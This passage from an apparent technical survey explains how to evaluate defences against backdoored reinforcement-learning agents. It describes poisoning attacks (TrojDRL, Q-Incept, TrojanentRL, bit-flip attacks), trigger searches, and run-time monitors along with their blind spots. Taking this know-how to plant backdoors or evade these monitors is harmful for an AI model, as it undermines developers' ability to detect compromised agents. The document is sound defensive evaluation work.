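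Persistence is easy to measure by showing the trigger once, removing it, and counting the steps until the agent plays normally again. A hard-coded backdoor stays active until its counter runs out, while a learned one stays active until the network's memory of the trigger fades, so its duration can vary from game to game.

The fail policy can differ too. Guo and colleagues tested agents that lose on purpose, agents that act at random once triggered and agents that stand still. The random and motionless agents failed in at most 39.4% of games with ants and 75.9% with humanoids, and PolicyCleanse found their triggers less often. All of these backdoors were learned, so changing the fail policy can alter a defence's results even when the implementation stays the same. Guo and Huang trained their Atari agents to take one target action when triggered, but describe the hard-coded version as containing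 a separate adversarial policy. If that policy chose varied bad moves, the two versions differed in their harmful behaviour as well as in how it was implemented.

### How the activation set affects a search

Suppose a defender shows the agent random inputs, and each one activates the backdoor with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent probes succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 1,000 probes, the chance of success is 63% if $q$ is 0.001 but only 0.1% if $q$ is 0.000001. For a 95% chance, the defender needs about $3/q$ probes, which is 3,000 in the first case and 3 million in the second. The backdoor may do the same harm in both cases when the attacker shows the real trigger.

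Colorful Memory, another of the games in *Backdoors in DRL*, shows how training could produce such a difference. The agent sees an object, walks down a corridor with coloured walls and has to choose the matching object at the end. In one version the trigger is a particular colouring of nine squares, each of which can have six colours, so there are $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ possible patterns. Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially if the walls resembled it. They do not report how close the resemblance had to be, but the effect of different tolerances is easy to calculate:

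| Squares that may be wrong | Patterns that activate the backdoor | $q$ | Chance that 1,000 random probes find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.01% |
| Up to 1 | 46 | 0.0000046 | 0.5% |
| Up to 2 | 946 | 0.000094 | 9% |
| Up to 3 | 11,446 | 0.0011 | 68% |

An agent whose backdoor still activates when three of the nine squares are wrong is thousands of times easier to trigger by accident than one that requires all nine to be correct. An attacker who wanted a small activation set could write an exact test (cryptographic backdoors go even further).

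Random probes are a poor way to measure $q$ when it is small. If none of 1,000 probes activates the backdoor, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that $q$ is below about 0.003, which does not distinguish any of the rows in the table. The evaluator knows the trigger, so a better method is to change one of its squares, then two, and so on, measure how often the backdoor activates at each distance, and weight each rate by the number of patterns at that distance. Patterns far from the trigger need testing as well, because those with eight or nine wrong squares make up 54% of the total. If just 0.2% of these activate the backdoor, they add as much to $q$ as a tolerance of three squares.

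This assumes that probes are random and independent. A search that learns from partial responses can do much better against a learned backdoor, in which case the formula would underestimate the gap between the two versions.

### Matching the two versions

The evaluator can remove many of these differences in advance by using the switch as the learned agent's teacher:

1. Train one clean policy and one fail policy, using the type of network that the learned agent will have.
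2. Combine them in a switch with an exact trigger test, and fix the schedule: the starting positions, the steps at which the trigger appears and how long it lasts.
3. Record games played by the switch and train the learned agent to imitate them.
4. Run both agents from the same starting positions and measure the differences that remain.
5. Build a second switch whose trigger test is as loose as the learned agent's.

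BackdooRL already creates its training games with a switch, so the first three steps require little extra work. An agent trained by the same imitation method, but without triggered games, is a fair benign control. Patch attacks that work by changing rewards have no separate fail policy for the two versions to share, so the evaluator has to train the learned backdoor first and then build a fail policy to match it. If the attack teaches a single target action, the fail policy is one line of code that returns this action. If the triggered behaviour is more varied, the trained network can serve as the fail policy, provided the program always feeds it the observation with the patch.

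For the fourth step, the evaluator can use Rathbun and colleagues' definitions of attack success and stealth. Attack success is the average probability of the target action in triggered states. Stealth is the average difference in expected reward between the backdoored agent and a clean one in ordinary states. Neither measure covers states that nearly match the trigger, so two agents can score the same on both and still have very different activation sets. The evaluator also needs to measure the activation rate at each distance from the trigger, how many steps the backdoor persists, and how many steps the agent takes to fail.

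The fifth step separates how loosely the trigger is matched from how the attacker implemented the backdoor. The evaluator can let the second switch accept patterns within some distance of the trigger, and adjust that distance until the switch's activation rates match the learned agent's. Alternatively, the evaluator can run the learned agent alongside the two policies without using its actions, and hand control to the fail policy whenever the learned agent's action probabilities are closer to the fail policy's than to the clean policy's. Evaluators can read these probabilities because they built the agent, even if the defender cannot.

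It is also possible to tighten the learned version. To reduce the misfires in Colorful Memory, Ashcraft and colleagues replaced half of the clean copies with ones whose walls were close to the trigger but not identical, and rewarded normal behaviour there. Misfires became less common and overall performance improved. An evaluator who does this as well has four agents to test:

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
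|---|---|---|
| Learned | Ordinary poisoned training | Training with near misses added |
| Hard-coded | Switch with a loosened test | Switch with an exact test |

If a defence catches both loose versions and misses both strict ones, the size of the activation set explains its results, and the evaluator should not attribute them to hard-coding itself. If it catches the learned agent but misses the switch when both are equally loose, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the fail policy or the information available to the detector. Guo and Huang did not test a loosened switch, so their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

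Each learned agent should have its own matched hard-coded switch, because training runs differ. A single switch compared with fifty trained networks would count as only one case, however many games it played.

### Backdoors between the two

Several recent attacks fit neither description neatly, including some learned backdoors that need less access than TrojDRL or BackdooRL. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces Q-Incept, which Guo and Huang call Q-Inception. This attack keeps its altered rewards within the game's natural range. In the Atari game Q*bert, TrojDRL and an unrestricted SleeperNets produced obvious spikes in the training rewards, while Q-Incept's rewards looked normal. But the attack also needs to manipulate the training data further, which is the "inception" of the title. Without that step, it succeeded at most 5% of the time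 in a network-defence simulation.

Liu and colleagues go further by leaving the victim's rewards and observations unchanged. Their attacker supplies an opponent for the victim to train against. This opponent sometimes performs the trigger and observes the victim's response. If the victim makes the bad moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, and the victim learns that those moves earn reward. In experiments on games such as Pong and Boxing, they poisoned 3% of the training experience, after which more than 90% of triggered actions succeeded and the victim's average return fell by over 80%.

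Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes attacks on other parts of the supply chain. Two of them also appear in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, which Vyas wrote with four co-authors. The TrojanentRL attack corrupts the rollout buffer, which stores recent experience for training, and leaves the main program unchanged. The victim then trains the backdoor into its own network.

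Q-Incept, the supply-chain opponent and TrojanentRL all produce learned backdoors, as far as a defender who sees only the finished agent is concerned. The choice of method affects who could have planted the backdoor and whether the developer might have noticed, but training still determines which inputs besides the intended trigger activate it. An evaluator can use any of the three as the learned version, but should measure the activation set each time because different poisoning methods may produce different ones.

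The joint paper's other attack, InfrectroRL, edits the network's parameters so that a visual patch forces a chosen action. It is closer to a real intermediate case, because the backdoor sits inside the network, as a learned one does, but the attacker writes it in directly, as with a switch. Vyas found it effective at every patch size tested, from 1 to 12. Its activation set could be as small as an exact test's or as large as a trained backdoor's, and a behavioural detector should respond to the size of that set rather than to where the backdoor is stored.

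The thesis also describes InfRLhammer, which uses a hardware fault to flip bits in the computer's memory and change the network while it is running. The agent is clean until the attacker does this, so no test before deployment can find the backdoor. This attack therefore belongs only in tests of run-time monitors.

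## Testing defences that search for the trigger before deployment

A trigger search tries candidate triggers on the suspect agent, measures how much damage each does, and uses the results to choose the next candidate. If a candidate does enough damage, the search reports a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and B3D look for a patch of pixels, PolicyCleanse looks for a sequence of moves by an opponent, and Plan2Cleanse can look for either.

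### Looking for a patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. In an image classifier, the attacker's patch has to send any picture, whatever it shows, to one chosen class, and it has to be small to escape notice. A much smaller change should therefore be enough to reach the infected class than to reach any other. They write a patched picture as

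$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

where $x$ is the original picture, the mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers and how strongly, and the pattern $\Delta$ gives its colours. For each class in turn, the defender looks for the smallest mask that sends a whole set of clean pictures to that class, then checks whether one mask is abnormally small compared with the rest. A defender who has the network's parameters can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and can adjust the whole patch at once.

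In a game, actions take the place of classes. This suits the targeted version of TrojDRL, where the patch leads to one particular action, but it suits the untargeted version poorly because no single action becomes easy to reach. Pong also has only six actions, and six mask sizes are few for identifying an outlier.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data*, run the same kind of search without gradients. Their method, B3D, queries the network with many variations of the mask and pattern and moves towards the ones that score best. Other methods for image classifiers also need very little access. *AEVA* (2021) needs only the network's final decision for each input and 40 clean images per class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a candidate, keeps those that improve it, and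 occasionally accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

### Training an opponent to make the agent fail

When the trigger is a sequence of moves, the defender does not know how long it is, and each move combines many motor commands. Guo and colleagues leave this search to reinforcement learning. They give PolicyCleanse's opponent the suspect's reward with the sign reversed. Its $N$ steps of play are the performing phase, and the 50 idle steps that follow are the observing phase. The training objective is

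$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}R_t+\gamma^{N}B\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the opponent's network, $R_t$ is the suspect's reward at step $t$, and $B$ is a final payment that depends on the observing phase. The opponent receives 1,000 if the suspect fails in that phase and −1,000 if it does not. Guo and colleagues caught fewer backdoors when they shortened the observing phase for a humanoid, since a triggered agent takes time to collapse.

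For humanoids, failure means falling over. Ants rarely fall, so Guo and colleagues use a threshold on the total loss of reward. They run the suspect 500 times against a motionless opponent and take the median loss and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a run from that median. The threshold is

$$\text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

For example, with a median of 10 and a MAD of 2, a sequence of moves would count as a trigger if it reduced the agent's reward by about 21.9 or more.

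The trigger detection success rate (TDSR) is the share of random seeds on which the search finds a trigger. Guo and colleagues call an agent infected if the search finds a trigger on at least one seed, so the TDSR is not the share of backdoored agents that the method catches.

### Searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse doesn't train an opponent. Chen and colleagues look directly for the sequence of $L$ moves that costs the suspect the most reward from a given starting position $s_1$:

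$$\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_L}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}(-R_t)\;\middle|\;s_1\right]$$

They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a position in the game, and each branch is a move that the opponent could make there. The search repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. Follow the branches tried so far to a position where it will try a new move.
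2. Choose the move, sometimes at random from all possible moves and otherwise from the region around the best move already tried there.
3. Play the move, let the suspect respond, and continue the game to a fixed depth, which is 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants.
4. Pass the result back up the tree, so that each earlier move keeps the highest score that any of its continuations has produced.

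The "region around" a move is its Voronoi cell, the set of possible moves closer to it than to any other move tried so far. Suppose the opponent has a single motor command between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. If 0.2 did the most damage, the next move is chosen between −0.15 and 0.5, the halfway points to its neighbours. As the search tries more moves in that region, the cells become smaller and the choice more precise.

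The tree keeps the highest score, so one accidental collapse can make a harmless sequence look like the best trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore replay the leading sequences and accept only those that work reliably. When they added random noise to the rewards, Plan2Cleanse still found about as many triggers and produced no false ones in 100,000 episodes.

For pixel patches, the search needs to cover only one step. Chen and colleagues divide an Atari screen into 49 cells, paint over each in turn, and check whether the agent changes its action. If the action changes for exactly one cell, that cell gets a vote. For four designs of 4×4 patch, the correct cell received between 70% and 94% of the votes. The method works only on screens that already show the trigger, which Chen and colleagues supplied by using a poisoning rate of 10%. Locating a trigger that is already on screen is easier than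 finding an unknown one before deployment. Some of the percentages also rest on few votes. For the square patch, the correct cell received 14 of 15 votes in 1,000 frames, while the leading cell on a clean agent received 9 of 18.

A strict hard-coded switch could make this Atari version more successful, because hiding any part of the patch returns control to the clean policy. The exception is a patch that lies across two cells, because hiding either cell then changes the action and the voting rule discards the frame.

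### Gradients and search signals

The original Neural Cleanse cannot be used on a hard-coded agent, because a defender cannot calculate gradients through an if-then rule in a program that outsiders cannot open. The other three methods only query the agent, so they run on a hard-coded agent as easily as on a learned one. PolicyCleanse does use gradients, but only those of its own opponent. Missing gradients therefore do not explain the near-chance scores that Guo and Huang report for B3D and PolicyCleanse against hard-coded backdoors.

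A more likely explanation is that a strict switch produces no partial response to guide the search. The Colorful Memory trigger, for example, has nine squares in six possible colours. If the agent's reward fell a little for every square that matched the trigger, a search could settle one square at a time and would need at most 9 × 6 = 54 tries. If the reward falls only when all nine squares match, a defender with the same access can't tell from a failed try what to change, and has to search through about 10 million patterns.

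Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tree search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with more random seeds. This helps when the search was unlucky, but much less when it has no signal to guide it towards the trigger. Even 500 seeds with 1,000 tries each would have only about a 5% chance of finding the one correct pattern.

Plan2Cleanse still found triggers on nearly every seed when the two MuJoCo games gave no reward except +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. The search may still have had a signal to follow, because a learned agent that is only partly triggered may lose more games than usual, and wins and losses can then be used to distinguish good candidates from bad ones. With a strict switch, a near miss changes neither the rewards along the way nor the final result, so it gives the search no signal.

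The triggers that Plan2Cleanse found also differed from the attacker's. For humanoids, their average straight-line distance from the real trigger, measured between sequences of moves, was 2.51, compared with 3.70 for a clean agent's moves. For ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the search rediscovered the backdoor, which is reasonable for a learned agent that responds to many similar sequences. A hard-coded switch with a narrow tolerance would probably not be activated by most of them. An evaluator can easily check this by playing the sequences found on a learned agent against its matched hard-coded version.

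The reversed reward doesn't distinguish failures caused by the trigger from failures caused by the clean policy's ordinary weaknesses. A search that gets no signal from the trigger will still get one from those weaknesses, and may produce an opponent that simply plays well against the agent. The evaluator can detect this by logging whether the switch fired. If the agent failed while the switch stayed off, the search found a weakness in the clean policy rather than the backdoor.

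### Results on learned backdoors

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used the BackdooRL method to train ten backdoored agents per environment, mixing 2,000 normal games with 500 poisoned ones. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a particular limb, and others were random sequences. They ran each search from 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed.

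Two of the environments are versions of Run to Goal. The other is a simulated mobile-phone network based on O-RAN (open radio access network), a design that lets operators combine equipment and control programs from different suppliers. The agent decides which base station serves each phone and how much power to use. One phone belongs to the attacker and sends the trigger, a sequence of signal measurements. Chen and colleagues counted a trigger as valid if another phone lost its connection even though its signal had been stable. They sorted the backdoored agents into three groups by how often the attacker's trigger worked: almost always, moderately often, or rarely.

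| TDSR after 1,000 episodes | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| O-RAN, high responsiveness | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| O-RAN, moderate responsiveness | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| O-RAN, minimal responsiveness | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Plan2Cleanse performs best everywhere except on the most responsive O-RAN agents, where the two guided methods are about equal. For ants, PolicyCleanse did no better than random search at this budget. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants have a limited range of movement, so a random sequence is fairly likely to set off the backdoor. They also note that the original PolicyCleanse paper did not test random search for detecting backdoors.

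Random search also gives a rough estimate of the size of the activation set. By the formula for random probes, the rates in the table mean that about one random sequence in 1,100 set off the ants' backdoors, compared with one in 33,000 for humanoids. A high detection rate on ants is therefore weaker evidence of a good search method than a high rate on humanoids. (The estimate treats all agents and seeds as alike, and it counts every accepted failure as a backdoor.)

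In the O-RAN test, PolicyCleanse loses most of its success as the agents become less responsive, while Plan2Cleanse still finds a trigger on nearly three-quarters of seeds. All of these backdoors are learned, and responsiveness here means how often the correct trigger works. The least responsive agents are therefore not stand-ins for a strict hard-coded backdoor, which responds every time to the correct trigger and never to a near miss. Random-search results stay between 0.013 and 0.020 in all three groups, so the less responsive agents were apparently no harder to set off by accident. PolicyCleanse's poor performance with a weak signal suggests that a strict hard-coded backdoor would be difficult for it, and perhaps for Plan2Cleanse as well, but the test does not provide a detection rate for hard-coded agents.

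The results also depended on how far the phones were from the base station. When phones were so far away that a normal connection could carry less than 0.5 GB/s, Plan2Cleanse found triggers on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40%. Close to the station, where the connection could carry more than 5 GB/s, the two methods performed comparably because a strong signal masked the trigger's effect.

### How the budget changes the verdict

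Chen and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse on humanoids with 1,000 episodes per seed and got a TDSR of 60.9%. They report that Guo and colleagues' own results show about 80%, with 3,000 episodes per seed. Both figures can be correct, but comparing the 80% with another method's result at 1,000 episodes would be misleading. Even with the extra episodes, PolicyCleanse scored lower than Plan2Cleanse, which reached 99.7% with 1,000.

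An episode is an imprecise unit. A PolicyCleanse episode against a humanoid lasts 60 steps, while Plan2Cleanse looks 10 steps ahead. If both ran for those lengths, 1,000 episodes would give PolicyCleanse 60,000 steps with the agent and Plan2Cleanse 10,000. Chen and colleagues write that they matched the methods' step counts in order of magnitude, which allows a difference of this size.

Finding a trigger in a humanoid agent reportedly took Plan2Cleanse 46 steps on average and PolicyCleanse 765. But 765 steps is about 13 PolicyCleanse episodes, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to find any trigger on 39% of seeds after 1,000 episodes. The two figures must count different things. An evaluator can avoid this problem by logging every step on which the agent had to choose an action, including steps in failed attempts and replays, and plotting the TDSR against that total.

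The number of seeds is also part of the budget. If the seeds are independent, the formula for random probes applies, with each seed as a probe and the TDSR as its chance of success. On humanoids, PolicyCleanse (TDSR 0.609) would catch 94% of backdoored agents with three seeds, while random search (TDSR 0.030) would need about 100 seeds to catch 95%. With all 500 seeds, every method in the table would catch nearly every agent, so the large differences in TDSR mainly show how quickly each method works. Speed matters much more to a buyer who pays for each API query than to one who can run thousands of copies of the agent overnight.

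Backdoored agents differ, and the search may fail on some of them with every seed. PolicyCleanse's TDSR on the least responsive O-RAN agents averages 0.121, with a standard deviation of 0.133, which is larger than the average. If half the agents had a rate of 0.242 and the other half zero, adding seeds would never expose the trigger in more than half of them. The evaluator should therefore report each agent's result separately. Running 500 seeds on ten agents measures those ten precisely, but the sample is still only ten agents.

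The lowest TDSR that Guo and colleagues report for ants is 11.6%. At that rate, a defender using three independent seeds would catch only 31% of agents and would need 25 seeds to catch 95%. Guo and colleagues found that three seeds were enough, but that probably doesn't apply to the hardest agents.

### What to fix before the search starts

An evaluator who chooses the budget after seeing the results can make almost any of these methods look good or bad. The evaluator should therefore write down the number of steps, the number of seeds and the starting conditions before the first run, and use the same ones for every method. If a method needs trial runs to set its parameters, those runs count towards its budget.

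Random search should get the same budget as the defence and use the same rule for accepting a trigger. If it does nearly as well as the defence, as with PolicyCleanse on ants, the backdoor is too easy to trigger for the test to show whether guidance helps. If both find nothing on a hard-coded agent, the evaluator should loosen the condition that activates the backdoor and try again. If the defence starts to succeed before random search does, it is using the partial signal. Finding how strict the condition can be before the defence stops working is more informative than a single failure on the strictest version.

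Evaluations also need to run the full search on clean agents. The "Normal Agent" that scores zero everywhere in Chen and colleagues' comparison is a backdoored agent running without its trigger. Its scores show that the backdoored agents did not fail on their own, but not what a search would find in an agent with no backdoor. Chen and colleagues separately searched clean models and found no triggers, but they do not report how many they tested. Guo and colleagues searched 50 clean agents for each game and flagged none, so the false positive rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

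Large searches make false positives more likely. If a clean ant's losses followed a normal distribution, about one sequence in 32,000 would exceed the threshold of 4 × 1.4826 × MAD above the median by chance. A search of 1,000 sequences would then have a 3% chance of finding a false trigger, and 500 such searches would be expected to find about 16. Since one trigger is enough to call the agent infected, nearly every clean agent would fail a test that ran 500 searches. Both research groups found no false triggers, which suggests that real losses have thinner tails or that the replays removed the chance results, but an evaluator who changes the search budget has to check again.

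The rule for a valid trigger must set how many times each candidate is replayed and how many of those replays must succeed. A loose rule accepts candidates that succeed by chance, while a strict one can reject real triggers. If the attacker's own trigger works 30% of the time, it has only a 0.2% chance of passing a test that requires at least eight successes in ten replays. Chen and colleagues require a trigger to work "reliably" but don't give a number, so another team could apply the same rule and get different results for the least responsive agents. Their threshold for ants is also ambiguous, because the formula compares a standardised score with a limit measured in units of reward.

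Failure alone also does not prove a backdoor, as the clean runner in *Adversarial Policies* showed. Counting a fall as evidence of a valid trigger is fairly safe in Run to Goal, where the humanoids can stay apart, but not in Sumo, where the aim is to knock the other player over. The evaluator can replay each discovered sequence from the same starting positions against a matched clean agent, and accept it only if the suspect fails much more often. A real defender usually has no such agent, so the evaluator should use this comparison only for scoring and not give the defence access to it during the search.

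## Testing defences that watch the agent at run time

A run-time monitor has to detect within a few steps that the agent has switched to its fail policy. STRIP and SCALE-UP alter the agent's input image and check whether its action changes. PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard instead compare the agent's behaviour with a record of clean play.

### Altering the picture

STRIP blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and shows the blends to the network. An ordinary picture gets lost in the blends, so the network's answers vary. A trigger tends to survive, and the network keeps giving the attacker's answer. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

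$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{a}p_n(a)\log_2 p_n(a)$$

Here $p_n(a)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ for the $n$th of $N$ blends. Low entropy is suspicious. In Pong, a network that gives all six actions equal probability has an entropy of 2.58 bits, while one that gives the attacker's action a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01 has an entropy of 0.40 bits.

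SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values by several factors. Its score is the fraction of these brightened copies that lead to the agent's original action, and a high score is suspicious. If two of five copies lead to that action, the score is 0.4.

Both methods assume that a triggered decision is harder to change than an ordinary one. This assumption is less safe in games than in image classification, because a clean agent may also repeat one action for long stretches, for example while the ball is travelling away from its paddle. The trigger must also still work after the image is altered. A hard-coded switch that requires an exact pattern of pixels will usually turn off when the pattern is blended or brightened, and the agent then responds like a clean one.

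SHINE looks for the trigger among the steps that mattered most to a loss, so it needs to see how the game ended. It does not alter the picture to score a step. Guo and Huang built their version from SHINE's official code and from EDGE, a 2021 method for explaining an agent's decisions. EDGE fits a model that predicts a game's final reward from its steps, and uses it to estimate which steps mattered most. Guo and Huang write that they used "u" as SHINE's score for each step, but they do not define it there. In their own model, $u$ stands for outputs at a fixed set of reference points, which does not provide one score per step, so another team would have to guess which number to use.

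### How PolicyGuard measures unfamiliar play

PolicyGuard adapts the same kind of model to measure how unfamiliar the current step is, rather than to identify which steps explain the result of a game.

The first stage turns each game into a sequence of points. For Atari, a small image network compresses the last four frames. For MuJoCo, a network with two layers of 64 units processes the bodies' positions and movements. A recurrent network then combines each compressed state with the agent's action and a running memory of all earlier steps. Its output at step $t$, written $h_t$, is a list of numbers that represents the game so far. Another, smaller network turns the final output into a summary of the whole episode.

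Guo and Huang then fit a Gaussian process to the clean episodes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity from similar cases and also reports how uncertain each prediction is. It measures similarity with a kernel, in this case

$$k(h,h')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel equals 1 for two identical points and falls towards 0 as points move apart, at a rate that depends on the length scale $\ell$. PolicyGuard uses one kernel for steps and another for whole episodes, and adds them with learned weights. The model predicts each episode's final reward, and training adjusts the networks and kernels together to improve these predictions.

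A Gaussian process that kept all 4 million clean steps would need on the order of $(4\times10^6)^3$ operations, or about $6\times10^{19}$. PolicyGuard therefore summarises the clean play in $M$ reference points, called inducing points. Scoring the first $t$ steps of a game then takes on the order of $tM^2$ operations, or 72 million for 200 steps and 600 inducing points. The paper's text gives $M = 600$ for both kinds of game, but its table of Atari settings gives 100.

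The suspicion score is the variance of the model's output at the current step:

$$U=k(h_t,h_t)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\Sigma K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The first term is the uncertainty the model would have if it had seen no clean play, which is 1 for the kernel above. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that the reference points remove for this step. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ lists the step's similarity to each reference point, and the matrix $K$ lists the reference points' similarity to one another, so that near-copies do not count as separate evidence. The third term adds some uncertainty back, because the model has only estimated its outputs at the reference points. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the errors in those estimates.

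With a single reference point and an error variance of 0.1, a step with a similarity of 0.9 gets a score of 1 − 0.81 + 0.081 = 0.271. A step with a similarity of 0.3 gets 1 − 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.919, so the less familiar step counts as more suspicious, as intended.

The formula contains no rewards. They matter only during fitting, when they influence which situations the networks treat as similar. If two situations lead to the same final reward, fitting does little to separate them, so the networks could treat an unusual action chosen by the attacker as similar to ordinary play.

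### Completing the game with borrowed endings

The episode kernel needs a whole game, but a monitor has to decide at step $t$. Guo and Huang therefore build "pseudo trajectories" by attaching the later steps of a recorded clean game to the steps observed so far. They compute the variance at step $t$, repeat this with many recorded games, and take the interquartile mean of the results. With 64 recorded endings, this is the average of the middle 32 values. Fewer than 64 endings gave worse detection, and using up to 256 brought no clear gain.

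The borrowed endings affect the score only through the episode summary. The recurrent network processes the game from beginning to end, so $h_t$ depends on the first $t$ steps and is the same whichever ending follows. An evaluator can test whether the endings help by removing the episode kernel and scoring the steps again. If the AUROC stays the same, the defender can avoid processing 64 games at every step.

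An ending borrowed from a clean recording also rarely fits the game it follows. The ball may jump across the screen at the join, which makes even a benign game look odd. The suspect agent's share of the artificial game grows from almost none at step 5 to nearly all at step 190, so the score may change with time even if the agent's behaviour does not. Evaluators should compare triggered and benign steps from the same point in the game, and may need a separate alarm threshold for each stage.

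PolicyGuard worked about equally well for patches from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, according to Guo and Huang. They also report an AUROC above 0.85 for opponent triggers of 5 to 20 steps in both Run to Goal with ants and You Shall Not Pass. But in their main comparison, the AUROC for the ants against the learned backdoor is only 0.766, and they do not explain the difference. Detection became much worse when random noise in the states exceeded a magnitude of 0.2. The noise was harmless, so detection based on unfamiliarity should also get worse when a camera gets dirty or an opponent plays in a new style.

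### What PolicyGuard's theorem proves

Guo and Huang offer two theoretical arguments for the score. The first adapts a known result about Gaussian processes, that the variance at a given point approaches zero as the number of clean steps near it grows. This would make benign steps look increasingly familiar, but the result does not cover triggered steps. The result also applies to a model that keeps all its data. If the model instead uses a fixed set of reference points, extra episodes can only improve the placement of those points and the model's estimates at them, so the variance need not approach zero.

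The second argument is a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than benign ones. Its main assumption is that a triggered step lies farther from its nearest reference point $z_i$ than a benign step does from its own, by some margin $\delta$:

$$\min_i\lVert h^{\text{trg}}-z_i\rVert>\min_i\lVert h-z_i\rVert+\delta$$

This assumes much of what a defender would like to know. If a triggered agent moves left when left is the correct move, it may look entirely normal at that step. The evidence for the assumption is a set of t-SNE plots in which triggered steps form clusters away from benign steps and reference points. But t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve distances.

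Even if the assumption holds, the proof has two gaps. First, it treats the triggered step as farther than the benign step from every reference point, although the assumption covers only the nearest one. Suppose the reference points lie at 0 and 10 on a line, the benign step at 1 and the triggered step at 5. The triggered step is farther from its nearest reference point (5 versus 1) but closer to the point at 10 (5 versus 9).

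The proof then argues that if every similarity in $\mathbf{k}$ becomes smaller, the term $\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$ must become smaller too, because $K^{-1}$ is positive definite. But a positive definite matrix only guarantees that this term is positive. It can still grow when the similarities shrink, because $K^{-1}$ may contain negative entries. With two reference points whose similarity to each other is 0.9, the term for similarities $a$ and $b$ is

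$$\frac{a^2+b^2-1.8ab}{0.19}$$

A small example shows the order reversing:

| | Benign step | Triggered step |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the two reference points | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.59 and 0.34 |
| Distance from them, in length scales | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.03 and 1.47 |
| Uncertainty removed | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Uncertainty left | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The triggered step is farther than the benign step from both reference points, yet the model's uncertainty about it is lower. This is because the triggered step lies almost on the line through the two points, so the difference between their outputs indicates how the function changes in that direction. The benign step lies off to one side, where the two points provide nearly the same information.

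The last row of the table leaves out the third term of the score, which the proof does not cover. Including it can restore the expected order. If the errors at the two reference points are independent and equally large, the triggered step gets the higher score once their variance exceeds about 0.05. If $\Sigma$ is a fraction $c$ of $K$, with $c$ below 1, the score becomes $1-(1-c)\,\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$ and the reversal remains for every such $c$. The theorem therefore fails as stated, although it holds in some cases, such as when the reference points are so far apart that their similarities to one another are almost zero. $K^{-1}$ then has no large negative entries, and the proof's reasoning works.

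PolicyGuard may still work in practice. The evidence for it is experimental, and an evaluator who has fitted the model can measure how often the reversal happens. It would also help to test a much simpler detector that scores each step by its distance from the nearest reference point. If that detector performs as well as PolicyGuard, the Gaussian process adds little beyond the networks that produce $h_t$.

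### How BehaviorGuard measures drift

BehaviorGuard looks only at the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions. From clean runs, Yu and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. At each step they then measure how many standard deviations the action's current probability $p_k$ lies from its mean:

$$z_k=\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

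The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The step's Behavioral Drift Score, $D$, is half the sum of the squares over all $K$ actions:

$$D=\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_K^2}{2}$$ Suppose three actions have average probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, with standard deviations of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. If the agent now gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the differences are 2.5, 1.9 and 2 standard deviations, and the drift score is about 6.9. A step on which every probability was one standard deviation from its average would score 1.5.

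BehaviorGuard's averages do not account for the state of the game, and this can hide a backdoor. Suppose a simplified Pong agent with two actions moves left with probability 0.99 when the ball is on the left and 0.01 when it is on the right, and the two cases are equally common. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every normal step scores about 1. If a trigger makes the agent move left with probability 0.99 while the ball is on the right, that step also scores about 1. PolicyGuard could in principle detect the mistake, because it evaluates the action together with the state. BehaviorGuard works best when the fail policy uses actions in proportions that are unusual for the game as a whole.

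To judge a whole run, Yu and colleagues combine its average drift score with the share of its steps whose drift score is rare according to a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram). They convert each measure to standard deviations from its average on clean runs, add the two, and divide by $\sqrt{2}$. They raise an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs would cause an alarm.

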